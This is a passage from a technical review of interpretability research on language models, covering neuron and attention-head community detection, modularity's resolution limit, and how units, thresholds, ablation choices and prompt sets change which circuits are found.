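To measure this, they ran a separate comparison with graphs built from one million prompts. They randomly swapped neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved each community's size and layers and how often each neuron occurred. The shuffled communities explained 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the originals. So random groupings of the same neurons account for a little under a third of the coverage, and the rest depends on which neurons are grouped together.

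This is a demanding control because the shuffled communities consist of neurons that matter to some prediction. The comparison also included eight ways of scoring neurons, and scores that ignored gradients explained only 2.5% to 2.7%, less than the shuffled communities. But all of these runs used Leiden, so they don't show whether another grouping method would have found different groups that did as well.

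Leiden also puts each neuron in only one community at each resolution. Shilov and colleagues caution that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. A partition must then leave it out of all but one of them, and may separate neurons that work together. Pooling the six resolutions reduces the problem, because a neuron can belong to a different community at each one. Their method covers only the last token of each prompt, so it misses mechanisms that operate across several positions. They also found that the communities are sensitive to the prompts used to build the graph.

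Most of the communities do fairly simple things. A language model sorted 5,281 of them by apparent function and classified 42% as completing common phrases, such as "each other", and 20% as suppressing a particular word. Grammar accounted for only 3% of the communities but 15% of the prompts that the communities explained. Shilov and colleagues warn that some labels may be wrong.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

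One community makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama's most likely next word is "essential", at 75%. Ablating the community makes "crucial" the most likely, at 33%. The community passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, of which 99.7% ended in "an".

Shilov and colleagues then collected 8,000 other prompts ending in "an", without checking whether the community was active on them, and studied six of its neurons in six layers between 2 and 14:

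| What they ablated in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The six neurons | 4.99 |
| All MLP neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 |
| All MLP neurons except the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |

The six layers have 86,016 MLP neurons, and on most of these prompts the model gave almost the same predictions with only ten of them. Ablating six random neurons had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because few neurons matter on any given prompt. Removing just the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in their layers. Perhaps some of the other neurons promote the wrong words, and the six normally counteract them.

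Shilov and colleagues took 100 of the prompts on which the community passed and tested all 64 subsets of its six neurons, keeping the other neurons in the six layers ablated. The mean KL divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons present, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed. They describe this as redundant voting, in which neurons make unequal contributions that can partly replace one another.

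| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The layer-14 neuron alone | 0.68 |
| The layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.07 |
| The layer-5 and layer-12 neurons | about 0.2 |
| All except the layer-14 neuron | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

A method that tests one component at a time would classify all of these neurons as unimportant. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit could return the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons or, with a slightly different tolerance, the layer-5 and layer-12 neurons. Leiden returns the whole community because its neurons are important on the same prompts, and here the community is more informative than either pair. But communities are not always redundant. In one that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

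### Heads with matching weights

Groups based on activity or attribution depend on a choice of prompts. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, avoided this by building a graph from a model's weights alone. (This is a different Wang from the first author of the IOI study.) An earlier head writes to the residual stream through a matrix $W$, and a later head reads from it through a matrix $R$. The strength of the connection is

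$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $C$ lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when the directions that the later head reads are the ones that the earlier head writes. If the two had random orientations, $C^2$ would average $1/d$, where $d$ is the length of the residual-stream vector. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768.

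Each pair of heads has three such channels, because the earlier head can influence what the later one searches for, which tokens it matches and what it copies from them. Wang selected channels that are exceptionally strong compared with others of the same kind and layer distance. Of the 28,512 possible channels in GPT-2 small, 1,051 qualified. They form a connected graph of 133 heads and 717 links, with each link weighted by its number of selected channels.

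Louvain at its default resolution divided this graph into communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, with a modularity of 0.283. Nine of ten random seeds gave five communities and one gave six. The first seed's partition had an average adjusted Rand index of 0.84 with the other nine, with a minimum of 0.67.

Wang tested the individual channels against chance but reports no modularity for a randomised version of the graph alongside these results. The formula by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral gives a rough idea of what it would be. The calculation is not Wang's. With 133 nodes and an average of 10.8 links per node,

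$$Q_{\text{random}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{133}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{10.8}\right)^{2/3} \approx 0.27$$

Almost all of the 0.283 could therefore be due to chance. The formula ignores link weights and hubs, and it gave a slightly high value for the earlier random graph with 200 nodes, so the modularity expected by chance may differ from its estimate by a few hundredths. A better comparison would shuffle Wang's links while keeping each head's degree, then run Louvain again. Until someone does this, the modularity is not evidence that GPT-2's heads form modules.

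Agreement between seeds also supports the partition. It is higher than we would expect if many unrelated partitions were nearly tied, although Louvain's search can produce some agreement by itself. Induction heads, which copy earlier text by finding a previous occurrence of the current token and attending to what came after it, provide more striking evidence. Wang identified five from their behaviour, and all five are in the community of 30. Five heads picked at random from the 133 would all land in the same community only about 0.2% of the time.

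Wang also emphasises that the communities are vertical, since each spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers. This is unremarkable, because 19 heads picked at random from GPT-2 small would span about ten layers on average.

### What the resolution limit allows

The resolution limit also matters here, although Wang did not estimate it. For two groups with one link between them and one link each to the rest of the graph, the limit is about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal links. With Wang's 717 links it is

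$$\sqrt{717/2} \approx 19$$

if every link counts equally. Louvain used the weights, which add up to 1,051, and this raises the limit to about 23.

Seven heads in seven different layers, all connected to one another by single channels, would have only 21 links, the most that single channels allow. Modularity could merge two such groups because of one link between them. The five induction heads would have at most eight single-channel links, far below modularity's resolution limit, because two are in layer 5, two are in layer 7, and heads in the same layer cannot communicate.

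The communities that Louvain found are well above the limit, with an average internal weight of at least 100. But any of them could consist of several smaller modules. The community with the induction heads has 25 other members, and running Louvain at higher resolutions would show whether they stay together.

The limit is higher in larger models. Wang's selection keeps about 115,000 channels in Pythia-2.8B, which implies a limit of about 240, so groups of 22 heads could merge even if they had every possible single-channel link. The community that contains most of Pythia-2.8B's induction heads has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. It may be one large module, but modularity would probably also return a group this size if the model had many small modules.

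### Removing the copying community

Wang tested whether the community of 30 heads is responsible for copying. Each prompt was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repetition. GPT-2 small cannot predict the first block, where its average loss is 12.61, but on the second its loss is only 0.21. The difference, 12.40, measures how much the model benefits from copying. Wang used mean ablation and compared the community with matched random controls that had the same number of heads in each layer:

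| Ablated heads in GPT-2 small | Number | Copying benefit lost | Random controls (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| One previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other heads in the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Everything except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The whole community clearly matters for copying, and the highest of its five controls was only 4.9%. The previous-token head supplies information that the induction heads need, but removing it alone does almost nothing. Removing it together with the 24 other heads destroys most of the copying, even though the induction heads are still there, so some of the 24 can apparently compensate for the loss of the previous-token head.

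It is less clear that all 24 heads belong in the group. Removing them alone had less effect than the most damaging random control, which destroyed 36.1% of the copying. A useful control would remove the previous-token head along with 24 random heads from the same layers. If this also destroyed most of the copying, the community's boundary would mean little.

It is also uncertain whether the community is specific to copying. Ablating it raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, compared with 0.09 for ablating the five induction heads alone. Wang chose this community because its function was already known, and did not ablate the other four. So nobody knows whether they have functions of their own or whether removing one of them would leave copying intact.

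Wang repeated the experiment on five more models, with a second set of controls taken only from outside the community:

| Model | Heads in the community | Copying benefit lost | Random heads, same layers | Random heads, outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
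| Pythia 160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(A value above 100% means that the model predicted the second block even worse than the first.)

The replication is cleanest in GPT-2 medium, where the five induction heads alone accounted for only 4.7% of the benefit. Community detection therefore found a mechanism that examining only those heads would have missed. In GPT-Neo, removing random heads was nearly as destructive as removing the community, and Wang does not count the result as evidence. In Pythia 2.8B, the community fills more than half of many layers, so the same-layer controls had to include 222 of the community's heads. The other controls, which removed 443 heads from outside the community, are more informative. They left copying almost intact, so the community contains the heads needed for copying. But it includes 43%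 of the model's heads, which is too many for it to explain much.

### Groups matched to topics and skills

Some researchers have looked for modules on the scale of whole subjects, such as mathematics or writing. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, recorded the activity of neurons in three Qwen2.5 models on many texts. They then divided the neurons and the texts together into $K$ modules, so that every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one. Their algorithm maximises

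$$\underbrace{\text{mean activity of neurons on texts in the same module}}_{\text{activation modularity}} \times \underbrace{\frac{K}{\sum_k 1/(n_k m_k)}}_{\text{balance}}$$

where module $k$ has $n_k$ neurons and $m_k$ texts. This has little to do with Newman's modularity, since it uses no links and no null model. The balance term penalises small modules, so the fairly even sizes of the resulting modules come from the score, and the analyst chooses $K$.

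The algorithm beat five standard clustering methods on this score, which is unsurprising because the other methods are not designed to maximise it. A fairer test used the average activity of each module to predict a text's category. With 15 modules in the 7B model, a simple classifier was right 82.4% of the time using the algorithm's modules and 79.1% using modules from k-means, a standard clustering method. Different partitions can therefore be almost equally informative about a text's topic. Yu and colleagues compared their modules only with those of other clustering methods, and not with random groups of neurons, which would have been a useful baseline. Their main experiments did not ablate any modules.

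They also report a hierarchy of functions, because a programming module at $K = 10$ becomes several more specialised ones at $K = 20$. But any clustering method produces smaller groups when $K$ is larger, and a language model that summarises the texts that most activate each group will usually give it a more specific name.

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) tested whether such groups are useful for training. Their nodes were individual weight matrices in Llama 2 and two related models. They pruned the models to estimate which matrices matter for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, and had ChatGPT list the skills the questions require, such as planning or working memory. Two matrices were strongly linked if they mattered for the same skills.

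Louvain found communities of matrices whose mixtures of skills differed significantly. But when Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills by the matrices they share, the groups did not match the categories of cognitive science, such as memory or social cognition. The groups could still be right, since a language model need not organise skills as psychologists do.

The fine-tuning experiment is more informative. Bhandari and colleagues compared training only the community associated with a set of skills with training a same-sized random set of matrices. The community's weights changed more, but training it did not give clearly better accuracy than training the random set. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

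## How the choice of unit, threshold and prompts changes the circuit

Modularity can merge groups with fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ links because its null model depends on $L$, the number of links in the whole graph. This limit applies when a researcher runs Louvain on a graph of attention heads, but not to the circuits that ACDC, EAP-IG and learned masks return, because those methods have no null model and don't divide the graph into groups. They still favour circuits of a certain size and coarseness, which the analyst sets, often unintentionally, by choosing what counts as one component, how much to keep and which prompts to average over.

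### Fixed prices and relative cut-offs

Learned masks apply a fixed penalty $\lambda$ to each component in the circuit, so keeping a component is justified only if removing it would raise the KL divergence by more than $\lambda$. ACDC's threshold $\tau$ plays the same role for edges. Both resemble the resolution parameter $\gamma$ of the Constant Potts Model, because unrelated components elsewhere in the model don't change the penalty or threshold. The analogy is limited, because in the Constant Potts Model the penalty for adding a node grows with the size of the group, whereas a learned mask's penalty for each component is $\lambda$ whatever the circuit's size.

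Many studies instead keep a fixed share of the model, such as the 10% of components with the highest scores. If 20 of a model's 200 components do a task, the top 10% can be exactly the right set. If the model had 200 more components that played no part in the task, the circuit would contain 40 components, and 20 of them would be irrelevant. As with the resolution limit, the group that the method returns depends on unrelated parts of the graph, just as extra cliques on the far side of a ring change whether two neighbouring cliques merge. The algebra behind the resolution limit doesn't apply here, so there is no formula for the smallest module that such a method can find.

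A faithfulness target has a different problem, which is that it can miss weaker mechanisms. Suppose one mechanism supplies 90% of a model's logit difference on a task and a separate one supplies 10%. The smallest circuit that recovers 85% of the logit difference can leave out the weaker mechanism, however tightly that mechanism's parts are connected.

### Heads and blocks, or neurons

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how the choice of unit affects circuits. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They analyzed each task once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, and once with individual MLP neurons as nodes. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every node and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit $S$ consisted of the nodes that appeared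 in at least half of its per-prompt circuits $C_i$.

They measured consistency as the average share of a per-prompt circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they ablated each circuit by setting its activations to zero. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks. They used EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves attribution from layer to layer.

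| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but performance on a task drops about as much when another task's circuit is ablated as when its own is. Neuron circuits are specific to their task but change from prompt to prompt. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.

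Some of this trade-off follows from the size of the units. An MLP block counts as the same node on two prompts even if different neurons inside it contributed to the output, which raises consistency. It also counts as shared between two tasks that use different neurons in it, which lowers specificity.

Gemma 2 2B is an extreme case. It has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so its top 10% is 23 nodes. MLP blocks make up over 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in both Gemma models. Two circuits of 23 MLP blocks each would share at least 20 blocks whatever their tasks, giving a Jaccard overlap of at least 0.77. Each would leave only three MLP blocks for a matched random control. With these units and this threshold, Gemma's circuits could hardly have been task-specific.

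The low consistency of neuron circuits should also be compared with chance. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, so 3.9% of a per-prompt circuit is still roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons. If the top 10% were chosen at random for each prompt, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits. The recurring neurons usually matter too, although ablating those for IOI left IOI accuracy unchanged.

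Li and Subramani tried two ways around the trade-off. First, they replaced neurons in Gemma 2 2B with sparse-autoencoder features, which were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent. Second, they took pairs of head-and-block circuits and ablated only the components that belonged to one of the two. This usually damaged other tasks as much as the circuit's own task. The exception was addition, where ablating the exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

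In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, 14 of them MLP blocks and three of them attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the beginning-of-text marker, which suggests it has a general-purpose role. Li and Subramani point out that this sharing may reflect how the model works rather than a flaw in the method.

Changing the attribution method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

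### Overlap between the circuits of different tasks

Comparing circuits by their edges changes how much tasks appear to share. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) tested whether language models use separate mechanisms for language and reasoning, as the brain is thought to. They compared five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with five functional ones, such as IOI and Greater-Than, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%.

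The median overlap between two circuits was 0.11. Between two formal tasks it was 0.15, which is too low to suggest a single language network. The faithfulness target limits these overlaps because it determines how many edges each circuit needs. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement needed 0.71% of the edges and a circuit for remembering the colours of objects needed 3.00%. Two circuits of those sizes can overlap by at most $0.71/3.00 \approx 0.24$, when the larger contains all of the smaller.

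Every circuit included every MLP block. When Hanna and colleagues removed the parts that all circuits shared, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median overlap fell only to 0.10.

They got a clearer answer by running one task's circuit on another task's prompts. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 in the two directions between formal and functional tasks. All four values are low, but clustering the tasks by which circuits could perform them still separated the formal tasks from the functional ones. The separation was stronger when the units were whole components or single entries of their output vectors. Two circuits can therefore do similar work with mostly different edges.

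Comparing overlaps at different levels requires a baseline for the overlap expected by chance. Circuits of whole components took up about 25% of the model, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.14, which is more than the median overlap for edge circuits.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a small transformer on ten string operations that ought to share parts, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They then learned a mask over individual activations to find the circuit for each operation. The circuits kept between 13% and 39% of the activations, and most pairs overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. Random circuits with 16% of the activations each would overlap by about 0.09, but this baseline is too low because the masks concentrate on certain parts of the model. In the second half of the network, for example,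 the copying circuit kept little except the attention that reads the input string.

The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting had some of the highest overlaps, at 0.36 to 0.42, but they were not interchangeable, since none of them solved more than 27% of another's problems.

The faithfulness score could also be misleading. On the swapping task, the copying circuit scored 0.64 over all output symbols, because swapping leaves most of the string unchanged. It scored 0.01 on the symbols where copying and swapping give different answers.

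Mondorf and colleagues then merged pairs of circuits. The circuit for repeating a string solved 6% of problems that required echoing the last symbol, and the reversing circuit solved none. Their union solved 78% of these problems, which they take as a sign of some modularity. But the union solved only 10% of reversing problems, while the reversing circuit alone solved 96%. If the two circuits were separable modules, we wouldn't expect adding one to disable the other. Part of the loss may come from the ablation values, since they replaced activations outside the union with averages from the repeating task.

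### The case for neurons

Neuron circuits are useful only if researchers can tell what the neurons do. Many researchers switched from neurons to sparse autoencoders because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In 2026 several studies argued for returning to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features.

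In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons can be understood without a second network. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function. Cammarata notes that this estimate depends on the threshold below which an activation no longer counts, and on what one regards as a single thing.

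In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about who wrote one of the Gospels. This neuron could appear in circuits for two unrelated subjects, even though its effect is easy to describe.

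Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent related concepts. This fits with the low consistency that Li and Subramani found. A neuron can have a clear function and still be one of many that contribute to the same answer, like the six neurons that make Llama follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Different prompts may then put different neurons from such a group in the top 10%.

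There is less agreement about how many neurons a circuit needs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse. In one mixture-of-experts model, keeping only the most active neurons on each token, about 7.8% of those in the active experts, raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed with the same rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. A fixed cutoff, whether the top 10% or the top 1,000 neurons, is therefore a different test in a small model than in a large one.

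### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Even with the circuit fixed, its faithfulness depends on how researchers measure it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* compared seven earlier studies in 2024 and found that no two used the same procedure. It then retested the IOI circuit, which had a published faithfulness of 87%:

- Resampling ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
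- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions outside the circuit.
- Ablating edges instead of nodes gave higher scores, with a median well above 100% when the ablation also respected token positions.
- With mean ablation, the score rose with the number of sentences in the average. An online version of the study adds that about four sentences were enough to reproduce the published 87%.

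The order of averaging also matters. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives $2/2.25 = 89\%$. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real circuit, averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores. The percentages varied widely between prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average can be far off on many of them.

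These choices can also change which circuit is correct. The study used a toy transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter "x". One of its edges carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact.

ACDC had seemed to do poorly on toy transformers when it used corrupted activations because Conmy and colleagues compared its output with the circuit that zero ablation requires. ACDC and two other methods scored perfectly when compared with the circuit that resampling requires. The correct circuit for a set of prompts therefore depends on the type of ablation.

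### Ties, thresholds and what to report

In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) looked for similar problems in comparisons between models. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They knew the rules behind every proof, so they could attribute differences between circuits to the method with more confidence than they could with ordinary text. They mainly compared an ordinary model with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero.

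Sheng and Fu ranked each model's attention heads by how many of the circuit's connections ran through them, and compared the top ten. The average overlap was 0.666, about what two lists of ten would have if they shared eight heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in the model, which favours the same heads in both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.028. The paper's original abstract, from July 2026, had described the set of selected heads as stable.

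Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, barely above the random baseline of 0.155. Even a high overlap can be close to chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model, the two versions overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but the random baseline for the sparse model was 0.75 to 0.77.

They also varied the pruning threshold, which was the loss they allowed after ablating everything outside the circuit. They ranked three training methods by the size of the resulting circuits, and the ranking changed when they raised the threshold from 0.04 to 0.08. A claim that one training method produces smaller circuits could therefore depend on the threshold. Other choices mattered less. An attention head's "query" and "key" determine where it attends, and representing these as one node or two never changed the ranking.

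One result supports a more modular view of circuits. Some proofs combine two rules, and their circuits contained components absent from the circuits for either rule alone. In the sparse model, ablating these extra components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. These components were far more task-specific than most of the exclusive components Li and Subramani tested, perhaps because the units here were single neurons and attention channels in a sparse model.

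Sheng and Fu recommend that every circuit study report:

- which graph it extracted, by what rule and with what pruning threshold
- how it scored components and broke ties
- whether queries and keys were separate nodes
- the level at which it compared circuits, such as heads or connections
- the random baseline and any control experiments

### How pooled prompts hide a mechanism or merge two

Most methods average each edge's score over all the prompts. Suppose an edge has an effect of $s$ on $n_A$ prompts and no effect on the rest of a set of $N$ prompts. Its average score is $s\,n_A/N$, so with a cut-off of $\tau$ it stays in the circuit only if

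$$N < \frac{s\,n_A}{\tau}$$

If the edge has an effect of 0.5 on 100 prompts and the cut-off is 0.1, it disappears once the set has more than 500 prompts, even though the model and those 100 prompts haven't changed. This is the closest counterpart in targeted circuit discovery to the resolution limit, with $N$ in the role of the total number of links $L$, except that the small mechanism drops out of the circuit instead of merging with a neighbour.

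Merging happens when two mechanisms each have enough prompts to pass the cut-off. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced it deliberately by mixing two tasks. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B and kept the top 5% of edges:

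| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Neither task's circuit can do the other task, but the circuit from the mixture can do both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The model has about a million edges, so a circuit with 5% of them has room for both mechanisms. The mixed circuit's faithfulness alone would give a researcher no reason to suspect that it contains two mechanisms.

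The same thing could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example IOI with three people instead of two, and found a circuit for each. They tested whether each circuit remained faithful on other variants of the same task, allowing for sampling noise. Across three models, both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. Only one transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in seven. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object.

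One-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may include the other, so the seven pairs without any transfer are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Edge overlap would not have revealed most of these differences, since its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs with no transfer. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that even new prompts of the same kind can change a circuit.

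### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose dividing the prompts into groups before looking for circuits. Their version of this approach, DCD-Cluster, has five steps:

1. Calculate an attribution score for every edge on every prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution.
3. Compress these long lists of marked edges to 20 numbers per prompt.
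4. Divide the prompts into $K$ groups with k-means.
5. Run an ordinary circuit-discovery method on each group.

This is a true partition, but of prompts rather than components, and $K$ sets how fine it is. For mixtures of tasks, Rai and colleagues chose $K$ with the gap statistic, which compares how compact the groups are with how compact they would be in random data.

The method found seven groups in a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts for GPT-2 small, and each group contained prompts from only one task. The circuits were faithful on their own task, but their faithfulness was close to zero on nearly all prompts from the other. Random groups of prompts produced circuits that worked on both tasks, so splitting the data does not by itself explain the separation.

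Seven groups may still be too many. Three of them contained only sequence-completion prompts, but they didn't match the three variants of that task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for those variants had all transferred to one another, so there was little evidence that the variants used three separate mechanisms.

For mixtures of variants within one task, the gap statistic produced too many groups, so Rai and colleagues set $K$ to the known number of variants. A researcher with a new dataset would not know that number. With $K$ set this way, the method put the two variants' prompts mostly in different groups in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. The resulting circuits showed a clear division between the variants in four of these pairs and a weaker one in a fifth, while random groups showed a division in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method's groups were not consistently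 more structured than random ones.

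## Different circuits for the same behaviour

Even when researchers agree on the unit, the threshold and the prompts, a model may have many circuits that pass the same tests. Community detection has the same problem when partitions score almost equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence permits only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where they ask whether a network's behaviour has only one explanation that meets the field's criteria.

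### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check a huge number of candidate explanations one by one. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in two directions:

- **Circuit first.** List every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output, run it with the rest of the network deleted, and keep it if it gets every answer right. Then look for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that match the activations of its neurons.
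- **Algorithm first.** Write down a way to build XOR from simpler gates, then look for neurons that play the part of each gate. If an experimenter gives these neurons the values they have on another input, the output must change as the algorithm predicts.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits in one tiny network. Each circuit had 536 logic-gate interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations of the network. The algorithm-first search tested only two algorithms on this network, and both fitted it perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

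One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5. Both descriptions match its activations, and the number of possible interpretations of a network multiplies with each such neuron.

Some of the 85 circuits may be trivial variants of each other, because a circuit with an added useless connection still counts as perfect. But such variants can't explain why two different algorithms both fit, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't single one out.

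As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, even though the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network.

By contrast, the number of explanations fell significantly when a network of fixed size was trained to compute more logic gates at once, up to four. A language model's components must handle far more tasks, so the number of explanations may not keep growing at the rate seen in these toy networks.

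There is also a mathematical argument about large models, from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. (This is a different Chen from the first author of *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*.) They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output on a given prompt, so that a circuit's output depends on a sum over its edges. A graph with $E$ edges contains $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of $s$ edges. If a set of prompts allows only $K$ distinguishable patterns of output and

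$$\binom{E}{s} > K$$

then at least two circuits must produce the same pattern. With a somewhat stronger condition, two of them must also have few edges in common.

The graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and therefore about $10^{1937}$ circuits of 1,000 edges. But $K$, the number of patterns of behaviour we can distinguish, grows exponentially with the number of prompts. If we record one number per prompt and can tell 100 values apart, 969 prompts allow $10^{1938}$ patterns. That is more than the number of circuits, so the theorem no longer guarantees that any two circuits match. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only whether two circuits match each other. We have to assume separately that they match the full model, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

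### Searching for a second circuit on purpose

Chen and colleagues started from DiscoGP, which ablates with zeros. After finding one circuit $R$, they ran the method again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

$$\frac{\lambda_o}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is close to 1 if the new mask keeps edge $e$ and close to 0 if the mask drops it. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%. On eight other tests, the circuits in each pair overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies of at least 91%.

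Without the penalty, two runs that differed only in random seed produced IOI circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. An analyst who saw only those two runs might interpret the overlap as moderate stability and not learn that a nearly disjoint alternative exists.

Chen and colleagues then collected 20 IOI circuits with the penalty. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one, and they conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core. But each circuit kept about 3% of the edges, so if the edges had been chosen at random, we would expect none to appear in all 20. The 11 shared edges also matter to the task, since a circuit reduced to them still chose the right name on over 90% of prompts, and three of them were enough for 86.7%.

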